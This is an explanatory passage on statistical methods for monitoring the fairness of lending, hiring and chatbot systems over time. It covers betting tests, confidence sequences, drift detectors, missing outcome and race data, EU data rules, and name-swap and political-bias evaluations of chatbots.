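Now suppose that the system approves 50% of group A and 40% of group B. It approves only the person from group A in 30% of pairs (0.5 × 0.6) and only the person from group B in 20% (0.5 × 0.4). With k = 0.2, the logarithm of the stake grows on average by

0.3 × ln(1.2) + 0.2 × ln(0.8) ≈ 0.0101 per pair

To reach $20, the logarithm has to grow by ln(20), or about 3.0, which takes about 300 pairs. If the rates are 50% and 48%, a smaller bet of k = 0.04 works better, but the logarithm grows by only 0.0004 per pair. The gap is one-fifth the size, and the alarm takes about 7,500 pairs, or 25 times as many.

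An auditor doesn't know the size or direction of the gap in advance, and a bad choice of k slows detection. If both approval rates are 50% and k stays at 0.2, the stake typically shrinks by about 1% per pair. After 1,000 such pairs, so little is left that a new 10-point gap takes about 1,300 pairs to detect instead of 300. Chugg and colleagues therefore use a rule that starts k at zero and adjusts it after each pair based on past results. A negative k means a bet on group B. They proved that under this rule, if the unfairness starts late, detection slows by at most a constant factor. They also tested the rule by replacing a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. The betting method stayed within its false-alarm limit and detected the change sooner than the repeated tests with halved thresholds.

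Statisticians call a stake of this kind an e-process, and they now use e-processes to monitor more than approval rates. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) applies one to calibration. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) describes a monitor for loan models that takes each month's number of defaults as given and checks only whether the model predicted which borrowers would default. A recession that raises every borrower's odds of default by the same factor therefore doesn't set it off.

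### How long small groups have to wait

Each bet needs a new decision from both groups, so the smaller group limits how quickly a monitor can detect a gap. If that group has 30 applicants a month, a 10-point gap takes about ten months to detect and a 2-point gap takes about 21 years. Detection takes longer for a metric that counts only some applicants. For example, a comparison of true positive rates can use only people who would repay their loans. If they make up one in five of those 30 applicants, detecting even the 10-point gap takes more than four years.

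The auditor can detect a gap sooner by using the larger group's extra decisions. In Chugg and colleagues' method, the auditor collects decisions about the larger group until the next person from the smaller group arrives, then bets using the average of the collected decisions. If the larger group is so big that this average barely varies, detecting a 10-point gap takes about 150 decisions about the smaller group instead of 300. A better betting strategy can't shorten the wait much, because it is already close to the theoretical minimum.

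The absence of an alarm about a small group is therefore weak evidence that no gap exists. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out in *KAISEN* that a clean audit can mean that there is no gap, that the auditor looked in the wrong place, or that the group was too small. They divided synthetic patients in 15 ways, such as by insurance and income, and tested for gaps in error rates across 16 diseases. How often a gap was significant correlated with its size (rank correlation 0.56), but correlated more strongly with its size relative to the smallest gap that the sample could reveal (0.78). Operators should publish that smallest detectable gap with every clean result, so that readers know whether the monitor could have detected a gap of three points or only one of thirty.

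### Intervals that stay valid

A bet can raise an alarm but doesn't directly show how large the gap is. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents runtime monitors, programs that run alongside a system and update an estimate of its fairness after every decision. Each estimate is an interval, such as three to nine percentage points. The intervals narrow as decisions accumulate, and each update took less than a millisecond in the paper's experiments.

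These intervals can come with either of two guarantees. A pointwise guarantee of 95% means that on any given day, the interval has at least a 95% chance of containing the true gap. Over 1,000 days, such a monitor could be wrong on 50 of them on average. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) point out in *Algorithmic Fairness* that it will almost surely be wrong at least once if it runs forever, which is the problem of repeated testing again. A uniform guarantee of 95% means there is at least a 95% chance that every interval the monitor ever produces contains the true gap. Statisticians call such a series a confidence sequence. An auditor can build one by placing a separate bet against every possible size of gap and keeping the sizes whose bets have not yet reached the alarm level.

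The uniform guarantee makes the interval wider. After 1,000 pairs with approval rates near 50%, an ordinary pointwise interval extends about 4.4 percentage points either side of the estimate. A common formula for a confidence sequence, tuned to be tightest at that sample size, gives about 6.8 points. The narrower interval is enough for one annual report with a fixed date, but an operator who checks daily and acts on the first bad result needs the wider one.

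Both guarantees depend on assumptions about the system. Henzinger and colleagues' 2025 monitors model it as a Markov chain with fixed probabilities, a process in which the chance of each next event depends only on the current state. In their lending example, the state can include an applicant's group and credit score. If the monitor receives only the group and the bank's decision, the guarantees also require that the process has settled into a steady pattern and that the auditor knows a limit on how long the past continues to affect it.

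Assuming fixed probabilities rules out most fairness drift, including the feedback by which loans change borrowers' credit scores. An earlier paper, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues' *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023), describes a monitor that estimates the current gap between two groups' average scores while the bank's decisions are changing them. It uses a "change function", which specifies how each event moves the average. If repayment raises a borrower's score by one point and the group has 1,000 members, each repayment raises the group's average by 0.001. The monitor doesn't need the bank's lending policy, but it needs the right change function. If repayment actually raises scores by two points, the monitor's intervals will gradually move away from the true gap. The monitor also offers only the pointwise guarantee.

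A monitor has to make some assumption of this kind. Cano and colleagues represent decisions as coin tosses and show that measuring past fairness is easy, because the monitor only has to count the results. But no monitor can establish long-run fairness if the coin may change in any way at any time. A lender could treat two groups alike for 1,000 decisions and then begin refusing everyone in one of them, and a monitor could not have predicted the change from the first 1,000 decisions.

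Monitors are becoming easier to use. *FairMon* (2026) describes one with a graphical interface where an operator can edit the fairness rule and watch line plots of the important values. Its demonstration uses the COMPAS data, with a rule that limits how much the true positive rate and the false positive rate can each differ between groups.

### How large a gap to tolerate

Two real groups almost never have exactly the same approval rate. A monitor that tests for exact equality will therefore raise an alarm eventually, perhaps over a tenth of a percentage point. To allow for a tolerance, ε, Chugg and colleagues change the multiplier to

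1 + k(a − b − ε)

They place this bet and its mirror image, in case the gap runs the other way, and raise the alarm level from $20 to $40 because two bets give two chances of a false alarm. Detection takes longer when the gap is only slightly larger than the tolerance. Suppose the approval rates are 50% and 40%. A test of exact equality takes 300 pairs to detect the gap, a test with a tolerance of five points takes about 1,460, and one with a tolerance of eight points takes about 9,000.

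Over the summer, the warehouse company's hiring tool passed 28% of 1,000 men and 20% of 1,000 women. A bet against equal pass rates would typically have raised an alarm after about 340 pairs, a third of the way through. But the company's standard was the four-fifths rule. Testing that rule changes the multiplier to 1 + k(0.8a − b), where a stands for a man passing and b for a woman passing, and an alarm would take about 3,000 pairs. The summer's figures were strong evidence that the true pass rates differed but weak evidence that their ratio was below four-fifths. The company was still right to investigate, because rerunning the same applications through the old software took little effort and gave a clear answer.

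Outside auditors face the same difficulty when they can run only a limited number of tests. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) studies an auditor who can submit profiles to a system and see its answers but cannot inspect the model. After each answer, the auditor compares how well the data are explained by a gap within tolerance and by a gap outside it, using the best explanation of each kind. The auditor reports a violation if a gap outside tolerance explains the data about 16 times better, and compliance if a gap within tolerance explains them about five times better. The audit is inconclusive if it reaches 4,000 queries or runs out of test profiles before either happens.

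They tried this on models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, comparing men and women with a tolerance of five points. ACS and Adult are two census datasets. Each row covers 20 runs, and an inconclusive run counts as incorrect.

| Dataset and metric | True gap, points | Average queries, sequential audit | Correct verdicts, sequential audit | Correct verdicts, fixed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
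| Adult, selection rate | 17.2 | 191 | 100% | 100%, with 4,000 queries |
| ACS, selection rate | 9.2 | 2,349 | 75% | 100%, with 4,000 queries |
| ACS, true positive rate | 2.0 | 2,711 | 70% | 95%, with 4,000 queries |
| Adult, true positive rate | 7.5 | 2,751 | 20% | 100%, with 3,362 queries |

The sequential audit saved 95% of the queries when the gap was far above the tolerance. Near the tolerance, it saved much less and often reached no verdict. All the failures in the table were inconclusive runs. For another model, which complied, the audit wrongly reported a violation in two of 20 runs. Unlike the betting test, the audit has no proven limit on false alarms, because its stopping levels are rules of thumb.

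An auditor who sees the model's raw scores as well as its yes-or-no answers can sometimes use fewer queries. With the scores, the ACS selection-rate audit needed 708 queries instead of 2,349, but it was then testing for a gap in scores, which is not the same as a gap in decisions. Seeing the scores gave no advantage in the Adult audit of true positive rates, where most runs had been inconclusive.

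Scores can also reveal a gap that the current cut-off hides. Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson (2022), in *FairCanary*, give an example in which two groups both have a positive rate of about 95% at one cut-off, but rates of 60% and 90% at another. Their monitor compares the groups' scores at each level, for instance tenth by tenth from lowest to highest. They criticize the limits that practitioners set for conventional metrics as ad hoc, but somebody still has to choose the threshold that triggers an alert in their own system.

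### Detecting a change

Other methods detect that a rate has changed, whatever its level. A simple one compares this month with last month, but the operator has to choose the period by guessing how quickly changes happen. A short period gives noisy figures, and a long one hides recent changes among old data. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN, a detector that adjusts the period automatically.

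ADWIN keeps a window of recent results, such as one group's approvals and refusals. After each new result it splits the window into an older and a newer part at many different points and compares their averages. If the averages differ by more than a threshold, ADWIN drops the oldest results, and the window shrinks. Otherwise the window keeps growing. In the basic version, with n₀ results in the older part, n₁ in the newer part, n in total and a false-alarm setting of δ, the threshold is

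√[ ½ × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/δ) ]

With δ at 5% and 1,000 results in each part, the approval rate has to change by about 11 percentage points for ADWIN to detect it. If the newer part has only 100 results, the rate has to change by 25 points. ADWIN can therefore detect a large change quickly but needs more time to detect a small one.

*Preventing Discriminatory Decision-making in Evolving Data Streams* (2023) uses ADWIN to monitor accuracy and fairness together. When the error reaches a warning level, the system starts collecting new data in a separate window. If the error passes a higher level, the new window replaces the old one.

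ADWIN detects change, not unfairness, so a gap that has stayed at 20 points since the system's release will never set it off, while a closing gap may. The operator therefore also needs to test the size of the gap, and has to run ADWIN separately for each group, which the Veterans Affairs researchers did not do. ADWIN also limits the chance of a false alarm only at each step, not over the whole life of the system. Dalle Lucca Tosi and Theobald (2023) found that drift detectors in general miss few changes but tend to raise many false alarms.

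An older method, CUSUM (cumulative sum), adds up how far each new measurement exceeds its normal level plus a small allowance. The total never falls below zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Engineers usually set the threshold by running the monitor on data without a problem and measuring the average time between false alarms. Roy and colleagues tested this on their synthetic patients and found that the right threshold depended on which patients the random generator produced. At one setting there were 27 false alarms and eight missed changes, and seven of the eight misses came from different sets of patients than the false alarms. A hospital that copied another hospital's threshold could therefore get constant alarms or none.

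### Testing many groups at once

Adding groups increases false alarms in the same way as adding dates. If an auditor tests 20 independent subgroups once each at the 5% level, a fair system has a 64% chance of failing at least one test.

With bets, the auditor can raise the alarm level to compensate. Chugg and colleagues put the groups in a row and bet on each pair of neighbors. Twenty groups require 19 bets, so the alarm level rises from $20 to $380. Because the stake grows exponentially, this only roughly doubles the number of pairs needed to detect a 10-point gap between neighbors, from 300 to about 590. But comparing only neighbors can be very slow. Suppose five groups have approval rates of 50%, 48%, 46%, 44% and 42%. No two neighbors differ by more than two points, and the four bets need roughly 11,000 pairs. Betting on all ten possible pairings requires a higher alarm level, $200 instead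 of $80, but detects the eight-point gap between the first and last groups after about 820 pairs.

An operator with hundreds of subgroups may prefer to accept a few false alarms. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of flags that are false. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With 20 groups and a limit of 5%, the smallest has to be below 0.25%, the second below 0.5%, the third below 0.75% and so on. The auditor finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold, then flags that group and every group with a smaller p-value. If the three smallest are 0.1%, 0.4% and 0.7%, and no later one qualifies, the auditor flags three groups. A rule that guarded against even one false flag would require every p-value to be below 0.25% and would flag only the first group. Repeating the procedure every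 month brings back the problem of looking too often.

Fixed subgroups can also miss the people a system harms. For example, a system might treat women over 70 badly while the auditor only compares women with men. *GAAVI* (Cho, Dwivedi and Kallus, 2026) offers a test for a gap anywhere across a range of characteristics, including continuous ones such as age, without dividing people into brackets. An auditor can check for a gap continually, but the test's limit on false alarms is approximate and applies only after an initial period of data collection.

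Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, let the auditor choose subgroups during the audit. This suits chatbots, because their answers often need expert grading and testers may have only 10 to 50 graded cases. The auditor bets that a chosen subgroup's performance is below a required level, sees the result and then decides where to look next. The false-alarm limit still holds, and some audits reached a conclusion with as few as 20 cases. A second bet is against the claim that this auditor's strategy will eventually find a failing subgroup. If that bet succeeds, the system has passed this auditor's search. Zhou and colleagues warn against concluding more than that when the auditor is weak, because a poor search would also have found nothing in an unfair system.

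### Slow alarms and false alarms

An operator can have fewer false alarms by waiting longer. This table shows roughly how many pairs the betting test needs, using the best value of k for each gap:

| Approval rates | 10% risk of a false alarm | 5% risk | 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 30% | 56 | 73 | 112 |
| 50% and 40% | 230 | 300 | 460 |
| 50% and 45% | 920 | 1,200 | 1,840 |
| 50% and 48% | 5,800 | 7,500 | 11,500 |

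Reducing the risk from 5% to 1% makes the wait about half again as long. The size of the gap affects the wait far more, so a smaller gap can do more total harm before a monitor detects it, even though it is less unfair to each applicant. With a 10-point gap, about 30 people in the disadvantaged group lose an approval during the 300 pairs before the alarm. With a 2-point gap, about 150 do, because the system runs much longer before anyone can be confident that something is wrong.

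*E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) notes that if the test dates are known in advance, a method designed for that schedule can detect a real effect more reliably than one that allows checking at any time. A regulator that audits a system once a year for ten years would probably do better with McPherson's corrected threshold than with a bet. An operator who checks every day needs the bet or a confidence sequence. The 5% limit on false alarms applies to each bet separately, so if the operator starts a new bet after each software update, a false alarm becomes likely again after many updates.

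Even a proven limit can fail if its assumptions are wrong. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested a related monitor on forecasts of quantities such as electricity use and traffic. Its guarantee assumes that the order of the data doesn't matter. On artificial data that met this condition, the monitor raised a false alarm in at most one of 60 runs. On the real data, it raised alarms in all 135 runs. If the condition had held, the guarantee would have allowed about seven. The betting test for fairness assumes less, only that the expected difference within each pair is zero if the system is fair, but this can fail too. If women apply mostly in spring, when there are many vacancies, and men mostly in autumn, pairing them in order of arrival will produce a gap caused by the season.

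Han and Qu recommend that anyone who claims such a guarantee also report how often the monitor raises alarms on clean data. They also found that the response to an alarm can do more damage than the alarm itself. Their system adjusted its forecasts automatically whenever the monitor went off, and during one disturbance repeated alarms made its error 12 times that of the same system without the monitor. An operator who lets a fairness alarm move a cut-off automatically runs a similar risk, and people could lose interviews or loans, so it is safer to have the alarm start an investigation.

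## How is bias monitored when outcomes or groups are unrecorded?

Many operators lack the group or outcome data that a fairness monitor needs. A lender may wait years to learn who defaults, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The law may also bar it from recording applicants' race. A chatbot company usually has no record of who asked a question or what resulted from the answer.

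### Outcomes that arrive late

A bank that grants a five-year loan today may not learn until the fourth year that the borrower can't repay it. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this wait a blind period. It lasts days or weeks for card fraud, because customers have to notice the charge, and can last years in medicine. If a system becomes unfair during a blind period, the measured error rates still reflect decisions made before the change.

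An operator can shorten the wait by extrapolating from early outcomes. Suppose 40% of a bank's past defaults came within six months of the loan. If 20 of this spring's borrowers default within six months, the bank can expect 50 defaults in all. Solozobov warns that this method fails if the timing of outcomes changes or the early cases aren't typical.

Estimating eventual defaults from early ones can also fail if the timing differs between groups. If 40% of group A's defaults but only 20% of group B's come in the first six months, 20 early defaults in each group mean 50 eventual defaults in group A and 100 in group B. A bank that used 40% for both groups would expect 50 in each and miss the gap.

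### Outcomes that nobody learns

A lender sees repayment only from the people it approves. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels, and they can hide a large gap. In this example, a true positive is an approved applicant who repays:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay (the lender can't see this) | 700 | 700 |
| Approved | 600 | 300 |
| Approved and repaid | 540 | 270 |
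| Repayment rate among approved applicants | 90% | 90% |
| True positive rate in the lender's records | 100% | 100% |
| Actual true positive rate | 77% | 39% |

Suppose a lender's loans perform equally well in two groups. Its records will also show a true positive rate of 100% for each group, because the only people it knows to be good borrowers are people it approved. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that the gap in true positive rates between groups is always zero when measured only on approved applicants. For accuracy and the share of people who would repay, they prove that a zero gap among approved applicants doesn't guarantee a zero gap among all applicants.

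The selection rates differ, at 60% and 30%, but the lender could reply that fewer people in group B would have repaid, and no one can check this from its records. Group B's true positive rate could be anywhere from 28%, if all 700 of its refused applicants would have repaid, to 100%, if none would have. Group A's could be anywhere from 57% to 100%.

Even complete information about applicants might leave out people who didn't apply. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) asks whether an auditor of a hiring system should consider a company's own applicants or everyone who applies for similar jobs, since people may apply only where they expect to succeed.

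A lender can fill in missing outcomes by predicting whether refused applicants would have repaid, but errors in the predictions distort the measured gap between groups. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the estimated share of a group that would repay is off by r × e, where r is the share of the group that the lender refused and e is the predictor's average error for those people. If the lender refused 40% of group A and 70% of group B, and the predictor underestimates repayment by 10 percentage points in both, the estimate is four points too low for group A and seven points too low for group B. The groups would then appear to differ by three points even if they would repay at the same rate.

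Predictions can also conceal a gap. A predictor is trained on approved applicants, so it may be least accurate for people unlike them. Of the 700 people refused in group B, 430 would have repaid. If the predictor puts that number at only 150, group B's estimated true positive rate is 64% instead of 39%, and the estimated gap is two-thirds smaller than the real one.

Valdrighi and colleagues therefore set a stricter limit. To be sure that the true gap in accuracy is within five points, they require the estimated gap and the distortion from the predictor each to be within two and a half points. They estimate the distortion by giving more weight to approved applicants who resemble refused ones. Their training method also approves some applicants to learn from them. In simulations based partly on real data, it came close to the performance of a lender that knew every outcome.

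The simplest remedy is to approve a few refused applicants at random. Suppose the lender approves 50 from each group, and 20 repay in group A and 31 in group B. Scaling these results up to everyone the lender refused gives true positive rates of about 77% for group A and 38% for group B. The margins of error are 72% to 84% and 34% to 44%, so 100 loans are enough to show the gap. But 49 of the 100 borrowers default, which costs the lender money and damages the defaulters' credit records.

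Welfare offices can investigate people at random for the same purpose, and Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used a random sample as the baseline for its fairness tests. Random investigations mostly burden people who did nothing wrong, so an agency should investigate no more people this way than it needs to detect the gap it is looking for.

### What unlabeled cases can show

An operator that has no record of outcomes still has plenty of data about the people it assesses. It can infer more or less about bias from these data, depending on what it is willing to assume.

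Suppose that last year, half of one group's borrowers had steady incomes and half had irregular ones. Of those with steady incomes, 10% defaulted, and of those with irregular incomes, 50% did, so 30% of the group defaulted. This year, 60% have irregular incomes, and the lender doesn't yet know who will repay. If the default rate for each kind of income hasn't changed, 34% of the group will default. But suppose instead that more people have irregular incomes because more are heading for default. If defaulters and repayers are each as likely to have irregular incomes as they were last year, 51% of the group will default.

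Statisticians call the first assumption covariate shift and the second label shift. Asiaee and Aryan's hospital, where a disease spread in one group but sick patients looked the same as before, is an example of label shift. Both assumptions fit this year's applications perfectly. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that no single method of estimating accuracy can be right under both. Without some assumption that ties outcomes to the data, the operator can't estimate the accuracy of an arbitrary model. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that collecting more applications gives a more precise picture of who is applying but can't show which of the possible patterns of outcomes is the real one.

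The 2022 paper also offers a practical method based on the model's confidence. If the model was wrong on 10% of old cases, the operator finds the confidence level that 10% of the old cases fell below. The share of new cases below that level is the estimated error rate. On a test with pictures of living things, the estimate was off by about four percentage points on average when the new pictures showed the same subtypes as the old ones, and by about 11 when they showed new subtypes. An 11-point error would obscure most fairness gaps, and it arises when the model encounters unfamiliar people, which is what worries an operator most.

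Even a small number of recorded outcomes can make monitoring much more accurate. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 to 100 cases with known outcomes and 1,000 without. Its method estimates how several models' scores are typically distributed among positive and negative cases, then uses those distributions to estimate the missing outcomes. The resulting performance estimates had about one-fifth the error of estimates based on the known outcomes alone. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (2020) had reported a similar benefit for estimating gaps between groups.

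Shanmugam and colleagues' method requires both sets of cases to come from the same population. A lender's approved and refused applicants don't, so the method can't correct for selective labels unless the lender also approves some applicants at random.

A few checks need no outcomes, and the simplest is to compare selection rates across groups. Ferrara describes another, in which the auditor calculates how much each input raised or lowered each person's score, then trains a second model to guess people's groups from these contributions alone. If the second model guesses better than chance, the original system treats the groups differently, even if it approves them at the same rate. The test doesn't show whether the difference is justified, and the auditor still needs to know the groups of the people in the test.

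### Warning signs in place of outcomes

Proxy monitoring means watching signals that tend to change when performance does. Solozobov lists seven kinds, each with a blind spot:

| Signal | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| The system's scores | Outcomes that change while scores look normal |
| The inputs | The same, and it also reacts to harmless changes |
| The model's confidence | A model that stays confident when it is wrong |
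| Disagreement between several models | A mistake that all of them share |
| Complaints, manual reviews and overrides | Recent problems, because these take days or weeks to appear |
| Early outcomes | Problems that show up only in later cases |
| Approximate outcomes from other sources | Errors in the substitute itself |

Solozobov tested the first three on 590,540 online purchases, 3.5% of them fraudulent. A simple model was trained on the first month's purchases, and the signals then tracked it for five months. When random noise distorted some of the inputs, with or without false outcomes, the signals detected a problem in every month. When the inputs stayed the same but more and more fraudulent purchases were counted as legitimate, the signals detected nothing in any month, although the model's F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of frauds caught,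 ended at 0.008 instead of 0.142.

The experiment's design guaranteed this failure, since signals computed from unchanged inputs can't change. It is still a useful demonstration, although it concerned fraud, not fairness, and the changes were artificial. Something similar could happen to a hiring tool. If a company stopped training women properly, women with the same résumés as before would start to do worse in the job, and the applications wouldn't show it.

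Proxy signals are relevant to fairness only if the operator tracks them separately for each group. Complaints need particular care because people who distrust an institution may not complain, so a low rate in one group can mean either good treatment or low expectations. Solozobov concludes that operators also have to check real outcomes, at intervals no longer than they could tolerate a problem going undetected.

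### Groups that the law protects from being recorded

Laws against discrimination and laws on privacy can conflict. American lenders may not discriminate by race, but they generally may not ask for an applicant's race either. The exception is mortgages, for which lenders must ask. A bank can therefore compare approval rates by race for its home loans, but for its car loans it has to guess applicants' race.

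Using group data to monitor a system's decisions is legally safer than using it to make them. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) describes regulators and investigators who rejected methods that feed race into a lending model, but accepted the use of race to compare models that don't include it.

EU law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health, religion and political opinions, but not sex or age. The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems (the companies that develop or sell them) process such data to find bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since late July 2026, moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to organizations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. According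 to the preamble, bias can also come from how an organization uses a system, for example in risk scores for public permits.

The processing has to be strictly necessary, a limit that the EU's data protection bodies had asked for in January 2026, according to National Law Review. An organization also has to meet six conditions:

- Other data, such as synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job.
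- It limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
- It controls and documents access, so that only authorized people see the data.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

Two of these conditions make monitoring harder. An organization that corrects a bias in March and deletes the data must collect them again to check in September whether the gap has reopened. It can partly avoid this by keeping each group's totals, which identify nobody. The ban on access by other parties also prevents a company from using this permission to give its ethnicity data to an outside auditor. An auditor would need another legal basis, such as people's explicit consent.

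The regulation states that this wider permission creates no duty for the additional organizations to look for bias, so an employer that would rather not know about a gap can choose not to collect the data.

### Guessing race from a name and an address

American auditors often estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines census figures on who has a given surname with figures on where each group lives. As Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, set it out, the probability that someone with surname s in area g belongs to group r is

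P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / the sum of the same product over all groups

P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and P(g | r) is the share of the whole group that lives in the area. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and an area is home to three in every 100,000 Black Americans and one in every 100,000 white Americans. The probability that a person with that surname in that area is Black is 0.5 × 3 / (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1), or 75%.

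The formula assumes that within each group, surnames are spread evenly across the country, but Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S*, point out that Asian Americans named Kim are more common in Koreatown in Los Angeles than elsewhere. The method also depends on tables that few countries have. *ℓBISG* (2026) proposes a version that can work without the table of surnames by race.

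BISG classifies most people's race correctly. *STRATA* (2025) cites an error rate of 15.1% among Florida voters. But the estimated gap between groups can still be badly wrong, because it depends on which people are misclassified. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) finds that the errors are strongly correlated with race and with context.

For example, suppose a lender receives applications from 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people in two neighborhoods. The poorer neighborhood has 800 Black applicants and 200 white ones, and the richer one has 200 Black applicants and 800 white ones. The lender approves 55% of the Black applicants and 70% of the white ones, a true gap of 15 points. An auditor who doesn't know the applicants' race labels everyone in the poorer neighborhood Black and everyone in the richer one white, which is correct for 80% of them.

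| What the lender's approvals depend on | True gap | Gap with labels | Gap with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the neighborhood (50% in the poorer, 75% in the richer) | 15 points | 25 points | 15 points |
| Only race (55% of Black and 70% of white applicants in both) | 15 points | 9 points | 5 points |

If approvals depend only on the neighborhood, the auditor's labels exaggerate the gap, because the white applicants mislabeled as Black are those the lender treats worst and the Black applicants mislabeled as white are those it treats best. If approvals depend only on race, the labels shrink the gap because each labeled group contains both Black and white applicants. Xin and colleagues prove that this kind of mixing pulls estimates toward the majority group even when most labels are right. In the real-data studies they review, estimated race sometimes overstates gaps and sometimes understates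 them. A study of small-business lending cited in *STRATA* found that estimated race misstated approval gaps by up to 43%.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) proposed using the probabilities as weights instead of assigning each person to one group. An applicant from the poorer neighborhood then counts as 80% Black and 20% white. As the last column of the table shows, this method measures the gap exactly if approvals depend only on the neighborhood, but finds only a third of it if they depend on race itself. Weighting is therefore least accurate for the most direct kind of discrimination, and the auditor can't tell from the estimates alone which case applies.

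Some of the more recent methods that Xin and colleagues describe make the uncertainty explicit by reporting the whole range of gaps consistent with the data. Another corrects the estimate by assuming that, after accounting for location and other recorded facts, a surname affects the outcome only through race. This assumption is plausible for an automated lending model that never receives names, but less plausible for a landlord who reads them.

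Regulators have relied on these estimates despite their errors. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used them in a 2013 case against Ally Bank over car loans, and critics questioned whether guesses about race could support actions with such large consequences. Draft insurance rules in Colorado also anticipate their use. The estimates are a reasonable way to decide which lender to examine more closely. To watch for drift, an auditor also has to check that the errors stay the same, since a gap measured by neighborhood can change simply because people have moved.

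### Asking people, with or without a go-between

An alternative is to ask people their race, but many don't answer. The professional network LinkedIn had answers from only about 6% of its American members. Badrinarayanan and colleagues, who work there, rejected auditing only these members because people who answer may differ from those who don't.

They built a system that combines the survey with BISG probabilities without assigning anyone a race. One part of the company holds the data on race, and another holds the results of the AI system under test. The two exchange encrypted data, and the final output contains only group totals. The system also adds random noise to the survey data, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody can work out an individual's answer from the results of several tests. It deletes all data about individuals after each test, and members can opt out.

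Airbnb's Project Lighthouse compares how often hosts accept guests of different races. An outside research partner estimates each guest's perceived race, and encryption and grouping protect guests' identities. Perceived race is the right measure here because a host reacts to a name and a photograph without knowing how the guest identifies. Self-reported race would be a better measure for an automated lending model that doesn't use names or photographs.

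An outside partner gives users some protection against the company misusing the data, and could make the results more credible. LinkedIn did without a partner by encrypting data passed between its own departments, so outsiders have to trust the company to follow its own rules. Both designs leave errors in the estimates of race, and noise added for privacy makes gaps affecting small groups even harder to detect.

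### Chatbots and the user's name

Chatbot companies usually have no record of outcomes or of which groups their users belong to, and a request for a story or advice has no single right reply to check against. Researchers can still test for bias by sending the same request twice, changing only the user's name, and comparing the replies.

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a user's name changes ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT can remember a user's name between conversations, so they reran real requests with names associated with different genders and races. In one example, when a user asked for simple projects for "ECE", an older model suggested early childhood education projects if the user had a woman's name and electrical and computer engineering projects if the user had a man's.

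The researchers used a language model to compare the replies, so they could study a very large number of conversations without reading them. They found no difference in overall quality between groups, and harmful stereotypes in fewer than 1% of the cases where the name affected the reply. Open-ended tasks such as writing stories produced the most stereotypes. The figures describe models from 2024, but the method is still useful because it requires neither a correct answer nor the user's actual race.

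A name test needs a baseline because a chatbot often gives different replies to the same request. If replies to two different names differ in tone 12% of the time, and replies to the same name differ 11% of the time, the name accounts for about one percentage point. The test misses bias that a name doesn't trigger, such as worse answers to people who write in a dialect. It also misses bias toward or against the people the chatbot writes about. For example, a recruiter could get equally helpful summaries of candidates under any name, while the summaries favor men.

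### Measuring political slant

The 2025 US executive order on ideological bias in AI called for neutral models but set no metric for neutrality. OpenAI and Anthropic each published their own metric that autumn.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A language model scored the replies for five faults: giving political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering only one side, inflaming the user's language, dismissing the user's view, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal questions led to more bias than strongly worded conservative ones.

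OpenAI also applied the scoring to a sample of real use and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all replies showed signs of political bias. That figure depends heavily on what people ask. If only 1% of replies were about politics, it would mean that up to 1% of those replies showed signs of bias.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair consisted of the same request made from opposite political sides, such as for an essay in favor of each party's health policy. A language model judged whether the model being tested answered both requests equally thoroughly and willingly. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%.

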